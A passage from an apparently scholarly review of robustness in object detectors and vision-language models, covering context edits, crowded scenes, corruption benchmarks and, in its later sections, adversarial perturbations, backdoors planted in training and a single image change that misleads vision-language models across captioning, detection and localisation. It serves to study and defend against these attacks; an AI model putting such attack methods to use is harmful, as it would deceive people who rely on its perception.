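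### Replacing the object, or editing nothing

Researchers can also keep the background and have an image generator paint a new object into the scene. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) did this with COCO photographs and asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to name the object in a marked region. They also replaced some objects with new ones of the same category, a control that ContextShift lacks. The models did slightly better on these images than on the originals, so the painting itself did not appear to hurt their performance.

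Accuracy was about 80 percent for both the originals and the same-category replacements, 50 percent for other objects that suited the scene and 40 percent for objects that didn't. Most of the drop occurred even when the new object suited the scene, perhaps because the replacements were harder to paint or to name. Merlo and colleagues found stronger evidence that context affects accuracy when they covered the surroundings with noise. The more noise they added, the better the models named objects that didn't suit the scene.

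A much larger set of this kind is unsuitable for counting the objects that detectors miss. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO images, but kept an image only if the detector YOLOv8x found the new object. The set therefore excludes any new object that YOLOv8x missed because of its surroundings.

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 unedited COCO photographs. The models must say whether a photograph contains a particular object, which is either present but unexpected or absent but likely, such as a ball missing from a picture of a baseball field. The best of 18 vision-language models scored 79.6 on a scale where guessing gives about 50. In a small preliminary test on the same photographs, GPT-5 scored 100 on ordinary questions and 61 on incongruous ones. The unexpected objects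 were among the smaller ones in each picture, which explains part of the difficulty, but the models also missed more of them than of ordinary objects of similar size.

On the same test, the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 found 63 percent of the unexpected objects and correctly reported nothing for 81 percent of the absent ones. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, also open-vocabulary, found 92 percent of the unexpected objects but correctly reported nothing for only 55 percent of the absent ones. Context can therefore cause false detections as well as missed objects. ContextShift is poorly suited to measuring these false positives, and its count of them is low, because its backgrounds were chosen for having nothing to detect.

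### Training on changed backgrounds

Zlotnikov and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by retraining YOLO26M on COCO plus about 11,000 altered images. On 990 unaltered test images, every version trained this way missed 9 to 22 percent fewer objects than one trained on COCO alone. They report that AP50 rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904.

Those AP figures are doubtful. In every row, AP50 and missed objects per image add up to exactly 1, as they would if "AP50" were the share of objects found in a test with one object per image. Such a score doesn't penalise false positives, and the retrained detectors drew 22 to 36 percent more boxes. They may have become better at finding objects, or they may have found more only because they drew more boxes.

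After training on new natural backgrounds, the detector keeps 88.0 percent of its score on the four kinds of change it had not trained on, compared with 87.2 percent for the ordinary detector. The paper reports a much larger gain of 11.3 points because it averages the ordinary detector's score over five changes, including natural backgrounds, which are by far the hardest, and the retrained detector's over only the other four.

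## Simple and crowded scenes compared

A photograph of a busy street contains more objects than a photograph of one dog, and they are often small, half hidden or close to others of the same kind. Fog or blur should therefore reduce detection accuracy more in the street scene, and corruption tests seem to confirm this. Faster R-CNN keeps 60 percent of its clean score on Pascal-C, 50 percent on COCO-C and 33 percent on Cityscapes-C. PASCAL VOC averages 2.3 labelled objects per image and COCO 7.7, while Cityscapes consists entirely of street scenes. Michaelis and colleagues describe the PASCAL VOC images as rather simple, and mention the many small objects in Cityscapes when they report the poor result there.

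### Three datasets that differ in more than crowding

The table gives the scores behind those percentages. The last column is for the same detector trained on original and stylised images together.

| Test | Score | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Share kept | Share kept, stylised images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | AP50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60% | 70% |
| COCO-C | AP | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% | 59% |
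| Cityscapes-C | AP | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33% | 47% |

Pascal-C uses AP50, while the other two tests use the stricter AP. Corruptions make a detector's boxes less accurate as well as causing it to miss objects, so it will usually keep a larger share of its AP50 than of its AP on the same images. This probably explains some of the gap between Pascal-C and COCO-C, but the published figures don't show how much.

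COCO-C and Cityscapes-C allow a fairer comparison because they use the same score and Faster R-CNN performs almost equally well on the clean images of both. On the corrupted images, it scores 6 points lower on Cityscapes-C than on COCO-C. Mask R-CNN shows a similar pattern, falling from 37.3 to 18.7 on COCO and from 37.5 to 11.7 on Cityscapes. Corruption therefore hurts these detectors more on the street scenes.

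Crowding is only one possible reason. The objects also differ in size, Cityscapes has 8 object categories to COCO's 80, and the Cityscapes detectors trained on far fewer photographs. Training matters a great deal. Adding stylised images to it raised the share of performance kept on Cityscapes-C from 33 to 47 percent with the same test images, close to the 50 percent that ordinary training gives on COCO-C. But training can't be the whole explanation, since the three datasets stay in the same order when all the detectors train with stylised images.

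### Points lost and share kept

The same table supports the opposite conclusion about Pascal-C, because Faster R-CNN keeps the largest share of its score there but loses the most points. This can happen when two kinds of scene start from different clean scores. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent in simple scenes and from 60 to 45 percent in crowded ones loses more points in the simple scenes but keeps a larger share of its score there.

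| | Simple scenes | Crowded scenes | Scenes that look more fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 90% | 60% | |
| Accuracy, corrupted | 70% | 45% | |
| Points lost | 20 | 15 | simple |
| Share kept | 78% | 75% | crowded |
| Growth in errors | 10% to 30%, or 3 times | 40% to 55%, or 1.4 times | simple |

If corruption lowered accuracy by the same number of points in simple and crowded scenes, accuracy in the crowded scenes would fall to 40 percent. If it lowered accuracy by the same proportion, the figure would be 46.7 percent. The actual figure is 45 percent, so the crowded scenes lose fewer points than the simple ones but a larger share of their clean accuracy. Both measures are valid, and they agree when the clean scores are equal. The comparison of COCO-C with Cityscapes-C is therefore more informative than either comparison with Pascal-C.

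*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for crowd counting, shows the same reversal in real data. Hasan and Peng tested 26 models that estimate the number of people in a photograph. They applied 23 corruptions at three severity levels to 2,432 images from four datasets, then sorted each dataset into quarters by the true number of people. Corruption added an average error of 4.90 people in the sparsest quarter and 32.10 in the densest. As a percentage of the crowd, the added error was 8.70 points in the sparsest quarter but 4.34 in the densest.

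The figure of 32 people matters to someone who has to know how many people are in a square, but someone comparing models across venues of different sizes will probably prefer the percentage. "Sparse" is also relative, because the quarters are specific to each dataset. The sparsest quarter of one dataset includes images with up to 211 people, while an image with 168 people falls in the densest quarter of another.

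CrowdCC also handles missing people and differences in head size well. Seven of its corruptions can hide or remove people, for example by cropping the picture, so Hasan and Peng remove those people from the labels and adjust the error for the smaller crowd. They also scale some corruptions to the distance between neighbouring heads, so a blur covers fewer pixels in a dense crowd, where the heads are small, than in a sparse one. This keeps tiny heads from vanishing under a blur that would barely affect large ones. But because sparse and dense images get different blurs, the results don't measure how the same camera shake would affect both.

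### How AP rewards crowded images

AP also has a bias that can make crowded scenes look easy. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of the objects in both simple and crowded scenes and draws one false box per image. In images with 2 objects, it draws an average of 1.6 correct boxes for each false one, a precision of 62 percent. In images with 20 objects, it draws an average of 16, a precision of 94 percent.

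If corruption halves the number of objects found but the number of false boxes stays the same, precision falls to 44 percent in the sparse images and 89 percent in the crowded ones. The sparse images keep 72 percent of their original precision and the crowded ones 94 percent, although both lose half of their correct detections.

Some results for uncorrupted images do favour crowded scenes. *Why Domain Matters* (2026), a preliminary study of underwater detection, found that AP50 was about 8 points higher on crowded images than on sparse ones, contrary to its hypothesis. More objects went undetected in the crowded images, but the paper notes that each miss counts for less when there are many objects. The precision effect could also contribute, but it can't explain the whole gap because recall was about 8 points higher too. The paper suggests that neighbouring objects provide useful context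 and that crowded images contain more examples to learn from during training. The comparison involved no added corruption, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would persist in murky water or under blur.

### Showing a classifier only the object

Another approach is to crop each photograph to the object being tested. The original ObjectNet paper reported that image classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on its household photographs than on ImageNet. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of these photographs contain several objects, while the classifiers were trained on images that mostly show one. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 photographs, covering the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and tested six classifiers on the contents of each box alone.

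Accuracy rose by about 20 to 30 points compared with his own tests on whole photographs, and from 27 to 70 percent for bananas. The gain was only about 10 to 15 points over the scores ObjectNet's creators had published, probably because they prepared the images differently. Accuracy was still far below that on ImageNet, so clutter explains only part of ObjectNet's difficulty.

In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) applied 14 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, at three severity levels, to ten images from each of 113 categories. All three classifiers he tested were more accurate on the boxes around the objects than on the whole images, under every corruption and at every severity level. He concludes that restricting the input to the object makes classifiers more robust.

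Unlike most of the evidence on crowding, this test varies both the scene and the corruption. But cropping changes the size of an object as well as the number of objects. Borji resized both whole images and boxes to 224 by 224 pixels, so an object that spans a quarter of the photograph's width is 56 pixels wide in the whole image and 224 in the crop. An 8-pixel blur covers a seventh of the object's width in the whole image but only a twenty-eighth in the crop. Cropping also removes the surroundings, which can help or mislead a classifier, as the tests with changed backgrounds showed. The classifiers could have done better on the crops because there were fewer objects, because the objects were larger, or because the surroundings were gone.

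Higher accuracy on corrupted images also does not necessarily mean greater robustness, because the classifiers were already much more accurate on the clean crops. Without figures for the share of clean accuracy kept or the percentage points lost, corruption may have reduced accuracy equally for both.

Borji ran a second experiment to address the objection that ImageNet classifiers have simply not learned to handle scenes. He picked 1,000 COCO images from ten categories and trained three copies of a small classifier, one on whole images, one on object boxes, and one on only the object's pixels against a dark background. Their accuracy on 300 clean test images was 66.9, 78.0 and 80.3 percent, respectively. The classifier trained on cut-out objects also did best on corrupted images.

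Training each model on the kind of image it is tested on removes one explanation for the difference, but object size still differs between whole images and boxes. The boxes covered about a third of the image area on average, so cropping made a typical object roughly 1.7 times as wide and as tall. Blacking out the background inside the box should not change object size, and it added only 2.3 points on clean images, or 7 images out of 300. Borji writes that he chose models with about the same clean accuracy so that differences in accuracy would not be mistaken for differences in robustness. The 11-point gap between whole images and boxes is too large to count as about the same accuracy.

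### Aerial photographs

Aerial photographs can contain many small objects, such as the vehicles in a car park. He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, created DOTA-C by applying all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to the test images of DOTA, a dataset with 15 categories including planes, ships and vehicles. DOTA-C and Pascal-C both use AP50, which removes one obstacle to comparing them.

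A version of Faster R-CNN that draws rotated boxes fell from 73.4 to 38.9 AP50 on corrupted images, keeping 53 percent of its score. The four corruptions that Pascal-C leaves out are fairly mild. On the 15 that the two tests share, the detector kept 51 percent, compared with 60 percent for ordinary Faster R-CNN on Pascal-C.

This fits the idea that models are less robust on scenes with many small objects, but a 9-point gap is not large for these tests. He and colleagues also tested one detector, RoI Transformer, with several backbones. It kept 52 percent with a ResNet-50 and 64 percent with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, although its clean scores were about the same. Changing the backbone made more difference than moving from everyday photographs to aerial ones. DOTA-C does not sort its images by the number of objects, so it can't separate the effect of crowding from the effects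 of other differences between aerial and everyday photographs.

A companion test, DOTA-Cloudy, covers parts of the same images with clouds. He and colleagues extracted the clouds from satellite pictures by subtracting a brightness threshold, which turns the darker ground black, then added the result to clear aerial images. Detectors kept 79 to 86 percent of their AP50. In the paper's example, detections in the clear parts barely changed, and clouds impaired detection of large objects such as planes less than detection of small vehicles. The number of objects matters differently when a perturbation covers only part of an image, because a cloud may completely hide the only ship in a picture but will rarely hide every car in a city.

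### Rendered scenes

Computer-generated scenes avoid many of these problems because the program that draws a scene also sets the number, size and position of its objects. Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, rendered 10,000 scenes of simple solid shapes for each experiment and applied eight kinds of corruption to every scene. They chose severity from a continuous range instead of five fixed levels. In some experiments the corruptions also depended on one another, as they can in a real camera, where darkness leads to a longer exposure and therefore more motion blur.

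The six object-centric models tested learn to divide a picture into objects without labels. They were not naturally robust, despite the hope that representing each object separately would make them so. SPAIR, the best of them on clean images, had an average IoU of 73 percent between its outlines and the true ones. It kept nearly all of that under noise and blur, but fell to 58 percent with clouds, 47 percent with motion blur and 25 percent when the brightness curve changed. After a chain of seven corruptions it scored 37 percent. Lens distortion reduced its score to 40 percent, though some of that loss, as with elastic distortion, comes from labels that did not move with the objects.

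RobustCLEVR varies severity more finely than any of the COCO tests, but Drenkow and Unberath average their results over all scenes, however many objects each contains. Sorting the existing results by object count would be an easy first step. But when Drenkow and Unberath trained three copies of each model from different random starting points, the scores varied so much that they reported only the copy that did best on clean images. An effect of crowding would have to be larger than that variation to be convincing.

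### Counting objects

In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) systematically varied the number of objects. They drew images with up to 50 separate shapes, starting with black circles on a white background, and asked four open vision-language models how many shapes there were. They then changed one property at a time, such as the background's colour or texture, without moving the shapes.

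All four models' counting errors, measured as a percentage of the true number, grew as the number of objects increased. On backgrounds of a single colour, the smaller Qwen2.5 model's average error rose from 4 percent with fewer than 10 objects to 45 percent with 40 to 50. For images with 10 or more objects on coloured backgrounds, a version of Qwen designed to reason at length before answering gave no usable answer in 635 of 720 cases.

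The study includes no graded corruptions such as blur or noise. It does include textured backgrounds, which are a perturbation because they leave the correct count unchanged. The results therefore allow a rough test of whether a textured background reduces performance more in crowded images.

| Model | Under 10 objects, plain | Under 10 objects, textured | 40 to 50 objects, plain | 40 to 50 objects, textured |
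|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 3.9% | 13.7% | 45.1% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 5.0% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% |
| InternVL3 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 25.3% | 32.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 2.0% | 7.7% | 20.1% | 22.2% |

Texture adds slightly less error in the crowded images than in the sparse ones for three of the four models, but more for InternVL3. The added error doesn't rise or fall steadily across the groups in between either. With 30 to 39 objects, texture adds 18.5 points to the smaller Qwen model's error, about twice as much as in the sparsest or most crowded group.

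Whether texture has a larger effect in sparse or crowded images again depends on the scale. For the smaller Qwen model, texture multiplies the error by 3.5 in sparse images and by only 1.2 in crowded ones. Measured in objects, the effect is larger in crowded images, where the error grows by almost four objects (8.2 percent of 45), compared with about half an object in sparse images (9.8 percent of 5). The comparison is approximate because each average covers several wordings of the question, and there were more wordings for textures than for colours. Still, it shows that a model can get much worse with more objects without becoming clearly more sensitive to a perturbation.

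### Ways to measure complexity

"Crowded" can mean several things, and each has its own measure.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | number of labelled instances | how large or varied they are |
| Category count | number of different categories | forty bottles count as one category |
| Class entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each category's share of the objects | the total number of objects |
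| Object size | width and height in pixels, or share of the image area | how many objects there are |
| Size entropy | the entropy formula, applied to groups of similar size | whether the objects are mostly small or mostly large |
| Overlap | IoU between the boxes of different objects | which object is in front |
| Spacing | distance from each object to its nearest neighbour | clutter that nobody has labelled |
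| Background clutter | amount of edges and texture outside the objects | whether the background resembles the objects |

These measures can rank two pictures differently by complexity. A shelf with 12 identical bottles has a higher object count than a table with a cup, a fork, a bowl and a phone. But the shelf's class entropy is 0 bits, while the table's is 2 bits, the highest possible for four objects.

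*SortWaste* (2026), a dataset of images from industrial waste sorting, measures clutter with ClutterScore, which combines object count, class entropy, size entropy and box overlap into one number between 0 and 1. Detection got steadily worse as the score rose above 0.4, and AP50 was 0.60 for images with scores between 0.6 and 0.8. In that group, the high scores came mainly from the number of objects and the variety of their sizes. A combined score is useful for finding difficult images but less useful for explaining why they are difficult, because two images can have the same score for different reasons. Some images with little clutter were also difficult, possibly because the items were dirty, broken or crushed.

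Most of these measures rely on the labels, which are least reliable in crowded scenes. A later underwater study with the same main title, *Why Domain Matters* (2026), found that crowded scenes needed about four times as many label corrections as sparse ones, and small objects about four times as many as large ones. If COCO's labels follow the same pattern, its most crowded images contain more objects than are labeled. Missing labels can also hide part of the damage from corruption, as the example with the four apples showed, so a test that relies on the labels may underestimate the damage in crowded scenes.

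### COCO images sorted by object count

Pathak and colleagues pixelated COCO images and sorted the results of their open-vocabulary detectors by the number of objects in each image. The detectors kept most of their score when there was only one object. The share they kept began to fall above three objects and levelled off at around ten. Beyond 25 objects the results fluctuated, probably because few images contain that many.

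This is evidence that detectors lose a larger share of their score to corruption in crowded photographs, but it does not establish that the number of objects is the cause. Object size could also contribute. In a separate analysis, the same detectors kept much more of their score on large objects (at least 96 by 96 pixels) than on small ones (at most 32 by 32), and objects tend to appear smaller in crowded photographs.

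Pixelation makes object size especially important. At severity s, Pathak and colleagues shrink each side of the image by a factor of 2^s and then enlarge it again. At severity 4, an object 96 pixels wide shrinks to 6 pixels and one 32 pixels wide shrinks to 2, which is too few for any detector to do much with, whether the object is alone or in a crowd.

Other results in the study also suggest that object size affects robustness. Among COCO's categories, robustness had a correlation of 0.52 with average object size and almost none with how often the category appears. Parking meters, stop signs and toilets were the easiest to detect. At severity 4, the detectors kept about 60 percent of their score on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. Only about 10 percent of ODinW-13's objects are very small, compared with 42 percent of COCO's. But about half of ODinW-13's images contain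 a single object, compared with 12 percent of COCO's, so this comparison can't separate the effect of object size from that of object count either.

Pathak and colleagues found that overlap between objects made almost no difference, which they call counter-intuitive. They measured overlap by the IoU of the bounding boxes, which only roughly indicates how much of an object is hidden. For example, the boxes of a rider and a horse overlap heavily even when both are in full view. Large objects may also overlap more often than small ones, in which case the greater robustness of large objects could offset the harm from being partly hidden.

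The evidence so far for an effect on robustness is much stronger for object size than for object count. Corruption will probably hurt a detector more if it has to find small objects. If the objects are large but numerous, there is little basis for predicting whether corruption will hurt it more.

### A test that would separate the causes

A direct test would vary the number of objects and the severity of the corruption independently, and keep object size fixed. This is easiest with rendered scenes. Researchers would choose a target object, such as a mug 64 pixels wide, and render it with 0, 2, 9 or 29 other objects of the same size, none of which cover it. They would apply the same corruption to every version at severity levels 0 to 5, with the same random noise pattern each time.

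The score should depend only on whether the detector finds the target, at a confidence threshold fixed in advance. This avoids the bias in AP, because extra objects no longer raise precision. The target also appears in every version, so differences in category, pose and lighting can't explain the result. With p as the chance of finding the target, s as the severity and n as the number of objects, the researchers could fit

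ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·s + c·ln(n) + d·s·ln(n)

Here b measures the harm from corruption when the target is alone, c measures the harm from crowding in clean images, and d is the interaction between the two. Corruption does more harm in crowded scenes if d is negative, while the two effects just add together if d is zero.

This equation still has the scoring problem. In the example where scores fall from 90 to 70 percent and from 60 to 45 percent, d would be positive, which matches the comparison by points lost but not the one by share kept. Researchers can avoid this by using only targets that the detector finds in every clean version. Both kinds of scene then start at 100 percent, so the points lost equal the percentage lost. The remaining targets would be easier than average, so the researchers should also report the results for all targets.

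Even when object size is held constant, crowded scenes have less empty background and smaller gaps between objects than simple scenes. Thirty objects of 64 by 64 pixels cover 40 percent of a 640 by 480 image, while one covers about 1 percent. A further set of scenes could keep the count at 30 and either cluster the other objects around the target or move them away from it. If performance dropped only in the clustered scenes, the cause would be close neighbours rather than the total number of objects.

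In the example, the two losses differ by 5 points. The test would need about 2,500 separate targets in each of the four conditions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 1,000 per condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, too large for a clear result. Using the same targets in every condition would probably reduce the number needed.

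The experiment could also use real photographs. Researchers could take crowded COCO images, have an image generator remove the objects around a target, and corrupt both versions. To check that the editing itself does not affect detection, they would also need a version in which the generator repaints a similar area of empty background and leaves the neighbours in place. Researchers who already have a detector's results on COCO-C could instead compare objects of the same category and similar size in photographs with few and many objects, without making new images. This would not control for lighting or pose, but it would show whether the drop that Pathak and colleagues found above three objects remains after accounting for size.

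## Adversarial attacks on multi-object scenes

An attacker tailors an adversarial attack to a particular detector, so the detector's score afterwards depends on both its robustness and how well the attacker searched for an effective attack. If the detector keeps its score, it may be robust, or the attack may have been poor.

Researchers mostly test two kinds of attack. A bounded perturbation can change every pixel, but no pixel value by more than a fixed limit, ε. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 stays between 112 and 128, a change people rarely notice. A patch covers only a small area, but its pattern can be anything, so someone could print it and wear it on a shirt. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker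 sees only its outputs. Most tests are white-box because that comes closest to the worst case.

### Goals and measures of success

An attacker may want to hide one object, hide all of them, change an object's category or add an object that does not exist. *DETOUR* (2026) treats these goals separately for backdoors, which are weaknesses that an attacker plants during training. Its rule for changing a category counts an image as a success if at least one box has the attacker's target category and overlaps a real object closely enough. An image of five dogs therefore counts as a success even if only one dog is mislabelled as the target category. Taken literally, the rule would also count a correct box if the image already contained an object of the target category.

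*BadDet+* (2026), also about backdoors, counts attack success per object. Each object is tested in its own copy of the image, where only that object carries the attacker's marker. A second measure records whether the detector still reports the true category, because an attack may add a false label without removing the right one, as when a stop sign gets both a "stop" box and a "speed limit" box.

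A detector might find all five objects in a photograph of three people, a dog and a car, with no false boxes. An adversarial attack could then cause it to miss two of them.

| Measure | Two people vanish | The dog and the car vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Share of objects hidden | 40% | 40% |
| Success if hiding any object counts | yes | yes |
| Success if the goal was to hide the dog | no | yes |
| Success if the goal was to hide everything | no | no |
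| AP50, averaged over the three categories | 1.00 to 0.78 | 1.00 to 0.33 |

An "attack success rate" for this image could be 0, 40 or 100 percent. AP50 falls three times as far in the last column as in the one before it, because it weights each category equally and the image has only one dog and one car. A real test pools thousands of images, which reduces the effect, but an object from a rare category still affects AP more than one of the many people in COCO.

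Average precision (AP) is a poor measure of attacks that add false objects, because a false box with lower confidence than every correct one does not lower the score. Guo and colleagues list separate measures for the loss of AP, the drop in correct detections, the rise in false positives and the share of objects that disappear. Reporting all four would show which kind of failure occurred.

Both AP and attack success rates can overstate the harm an attack does. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes attacks that split the box around an object into several overlapping boxes, none of which has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. The object counts as hidden, but a self-driving car could still brake in response to those boxes.

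### The first attacks on detectors

Researchers first found adversarial attacks on image classifiers. A detector makes many more predictions per image. Faster R-CNN, for example, classifies about 300 candidate boxes. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) extended the attacks to detectors and segmentation models by targeting all the relevant candidates at once. The paper reports that detectors were harder to attack, and suggests this is because an image has far more possible boxes than pixels. A changed image can also lead the detector to propose new boxes, which it may classify correctly.

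The attack still worked, lowering Faster R-CNN's score from 69.1 to 5.9 AP on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. The root mean square change in pixel values was less than 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, whereas the brightness corruption can change them by 50 and do little harm. To check that the pattern of the change mattered and not just its size, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation. The detector then scored 68.7 AP, almost as high as on clean images.

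The effect of the perturbations depended heavily on the model's backbone. A perturbation computed for a Faster R-CNN with a small backbone also lowered the score of a version with the same backbone but more training data, from 61.1 to 22.2. The score of a version with a different backbone fell only from 69.1 to 66.0. This attack is therefore much less dangerous when the attacker doesn't know the backbone.

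### DetecBench: attacks and corruptions on the same detectors

The detection part of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 61 detectors from the MMDetection library, mostly on COCO, with a few on PASCAL VOC. It uses three general-purpose attacks, all bounded perturbations. FGSM computes its change in a single step, while BIM and PGD refine theirs over several steps, up to 20 in the main analysis. The corruptions are the 15 used in COCO-C and ten "3D" ones, all at severity 3. The 3D corruptions take the depth of the scene into account, so they look more realistic but take much longer to compute. (The list in the paper names only eight of the ten.)

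In this benchmark, a detector's corruption score is its lowest AP under any of the corruptions, whereas COCO-C averages over them. The detector's attack score is its AP under BIM and PGD.

Clean AP had a strong positive correlation with the corruption score. The paper's summary reports that the attack score correlated with neither, although an earlier passage calls its correlation with clean AP weakly positive. If the attack and corruption scores are uncorrelated, COCO-C can't help readers choose a detector that resists attacks, nor can an attack test help them choose one for bad weather.

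The evidence for this last finding is thin. Almost every detector failed nearly completely under 3D fog and two 3D motion blurs, so the worst-case scores are all very low, and the researchers concede that they allow hardly any conclusions. The worst-case scores can't be pure noise, since they correlate with clean AP, and average scores reportedly give the same findings. But the researchers lacked the computing power to attack Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO, the two detectors most robust to corruptions, and leaving out the top of the range tends to hide a correlation. (Another passage in the paper nevertheless lists MM Grounding DINO among the detectors that did well under attack.)

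The detection attacks may also have been too strong to reveal a relationship between clean accuracy and robustness. In the segmentation experiments, perturbations with ε = 8 made almost every model fail completely, and the results showed no relationship with clean accuracy. A strong correlation appeared when the researchers limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, but they report detection results only for per-pixel limits.

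Transformer backbones did clearly better than most convolutional ones under corruption, but only marginally better under attack. Average scores on 2D and 3D corruptions correlated very strongly, and the paper suggests that researchers who only want to rank detectors can skip the resource-intensive 3D set. That seems reasonable, but skipping it would hide the collapse in performance under 3D fog, since 2D fog is one of the mildest corruptions in COCO-C.

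The researchers chose general-purpose attacks because these work on every architecture, and they say they care more about relative performance than absolute scores. They acknowledge that such attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detectors. Missing these weaknesses could also change the relative results if an attack suits some architectures better than others.

### RobustDet and the price of robustness

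The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, with or without clean ones. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) extended this method from classifiers to detectors. Its detector, MTD, withstood attacks much better than a normally trained detector but was much less accurate on clean images.

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) traced this loss to a conflict in training. Training such a detector further on attacked images increased its errors on most clean images, and further training on clean images increased its errors on most attacked ones. The paper's detector, RobustDet, therefore includes a small network that classifies each image as clean or attacked and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly.

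RobustDet seemed to avoid most of the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness to attacks. On COCO, its AP50 on clean images was 36.7, compared with 42.0 for the undefended detector SSD and 24.2 for MTD. Under an attack on classification, RobustDet scored 20.6, compared with 0.4 for SSD and 13.0 for MTD. The results on PASCAL VOC looked even better.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, then repeated the PASCAL VOC test with a stronger attack. They kept the published RobustDet model and the limit of ε = 8, and changed only the attack's step size. They trained their own versions of the other detectors.

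| AP50 on PASCAL VOC | Clean | Attacked, Dong and colleagues | Attacked, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, undefended | 77.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT, another form of adversarial training | 51.3 | 22.4 | 21.0 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 0.7 |

(The clean scores are those of Dong and colleagues.)

In the retest, RobustDet fell from first place to last, below the detector with no defence. Li and colleagues found that its small network recognised only large changes, so an attack that moved in small steps could go undetected. They wrote that the earlier results gave "a false sense of security". Dong and colleagues had tried several attacks, including the one by Xie and colleagues, and varied the number of steps, but none of these attacks was adapted to the part of the model on which the defence relied. The retest also undermines the argument that general-purpose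 attacks are good enough for relative comparisons, because changing the step size alone reversed the order. Li and colleagues did not repeat the COCO test, but there is little reason to trust RobustDet's score of 20.6 there either.

Adversarial training makes detectors more robust to attack but less accurate on clean images. Li and colleagues got better results by starting from backbones already adversarially trained on ImageNet. On COCO, with ε = 4, this raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 under attack from 0.1 to 25.5 but lowered its clean AP50 from 62.2 to 49.3. A newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, improved these scores to 32.4 under attack and 55.4 on clean images. Three very different types of detector with a ResNet-50 backbone scored within 2.5 points of one another under attack, so the backbone seems to matter most here, as it does for corruptions.

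Attacks also sharply reduce accuracy on small objects. The ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN fell from 15.0 to 5.6 AP on small objects and from 40.7 to 22.2 on large ones. It lost more points on large objects, but it kept 55 percent of its score on them and only 37 percent on small ones. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each size follows clean accuracy, but these percentages suggest that accuracy on small objects falls more than clean accuracy alone would predict. Most of the added errors were missed objects and boxes on empty background.

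### One change, four tasks

A vision-language model can caption an image, detect its objects, name the object in a marked region and locate an object by name. An attacker usually can't know which of these tasks a user will request. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang et al., 2025) tested whether a single change to an image can mislead a model on all four.

Their benchmark, CrossVLAD, has 3,000 images from COCO's training set. In each, the attack tries to make one object pass for something else, such as a bicycle for a motorcycle, using one of 79 such pairs. Success has a separate definition for each task:

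| Task | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Captioning | the caption mentions the false category and not the true one |
| Detection | a box with the false category overlaps the object with an IoU above 0.6 |
| Region labelling | the model gives the marked object the false category |
| Localisation | asked to find the false category, the model returns a box that overlaps the object with an IoU above 0.6 |

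The researchers excluded images that already contained the false category, which avoids the problem with the rule in *DETOUR*. Without an attack, no image met all four conditions. With ε = 16, the attack that Zhao and colleagues developed had these success rates:

| Model | Captioning | Detection | Region labelling | Localisation | At least three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence-2 | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 60.9% | 47.1% |
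| UnifiedIO-2 | 66.2% | 53.1% | 68.6% | 52.5% | 65.2% | 48.5% |
| OFA | 39.4% | 31.9% | 43.5% | 42.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% |

If Florence-2's failures on the four tasks were independent, the model would fail on all four for about 24 percent of images. It did so for nearly twice that share, and 83 percent of the images that misled it in detection misled it in all four tasks. This supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation that the tasks share the same internal features, so a change to those features in one task affects the others too.

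When an attack targets only one task, its success on that task is much less predictive of its success on others. An attack aimed at Florence-2's captions succeeded on 93.5 percent of them, but it succeeded on all four tasks for only 21.3 percent of images. Testing only captions would have greatly overstated how completely the attack fooled the model.

The figures for UnifiedIO-2 can't all be right. If 48.5 percent of images misled it on four tasks and another 16.7 percent on exactly three, there was an average of at least 2.44 successful attacks per image, but the success rates for the four tasks add up to only 2.40. The discrepancy is small, and the figures for Florence-2 are consistent with one another.

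CrossVLAD covers only easy scenes. The object to be changed fills 10 to 50 percent of the image and is the only one of its category. No image has more than five objects, which is fewer than the COCO average. The success rules ignore the other objects, so caption errors about them don't affect the result. The detection rule also doesn't require the true label to disappear. The perturbation limit (ε) of 16 is four times the one Li and colleagues used on COCO, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

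### Patches on people

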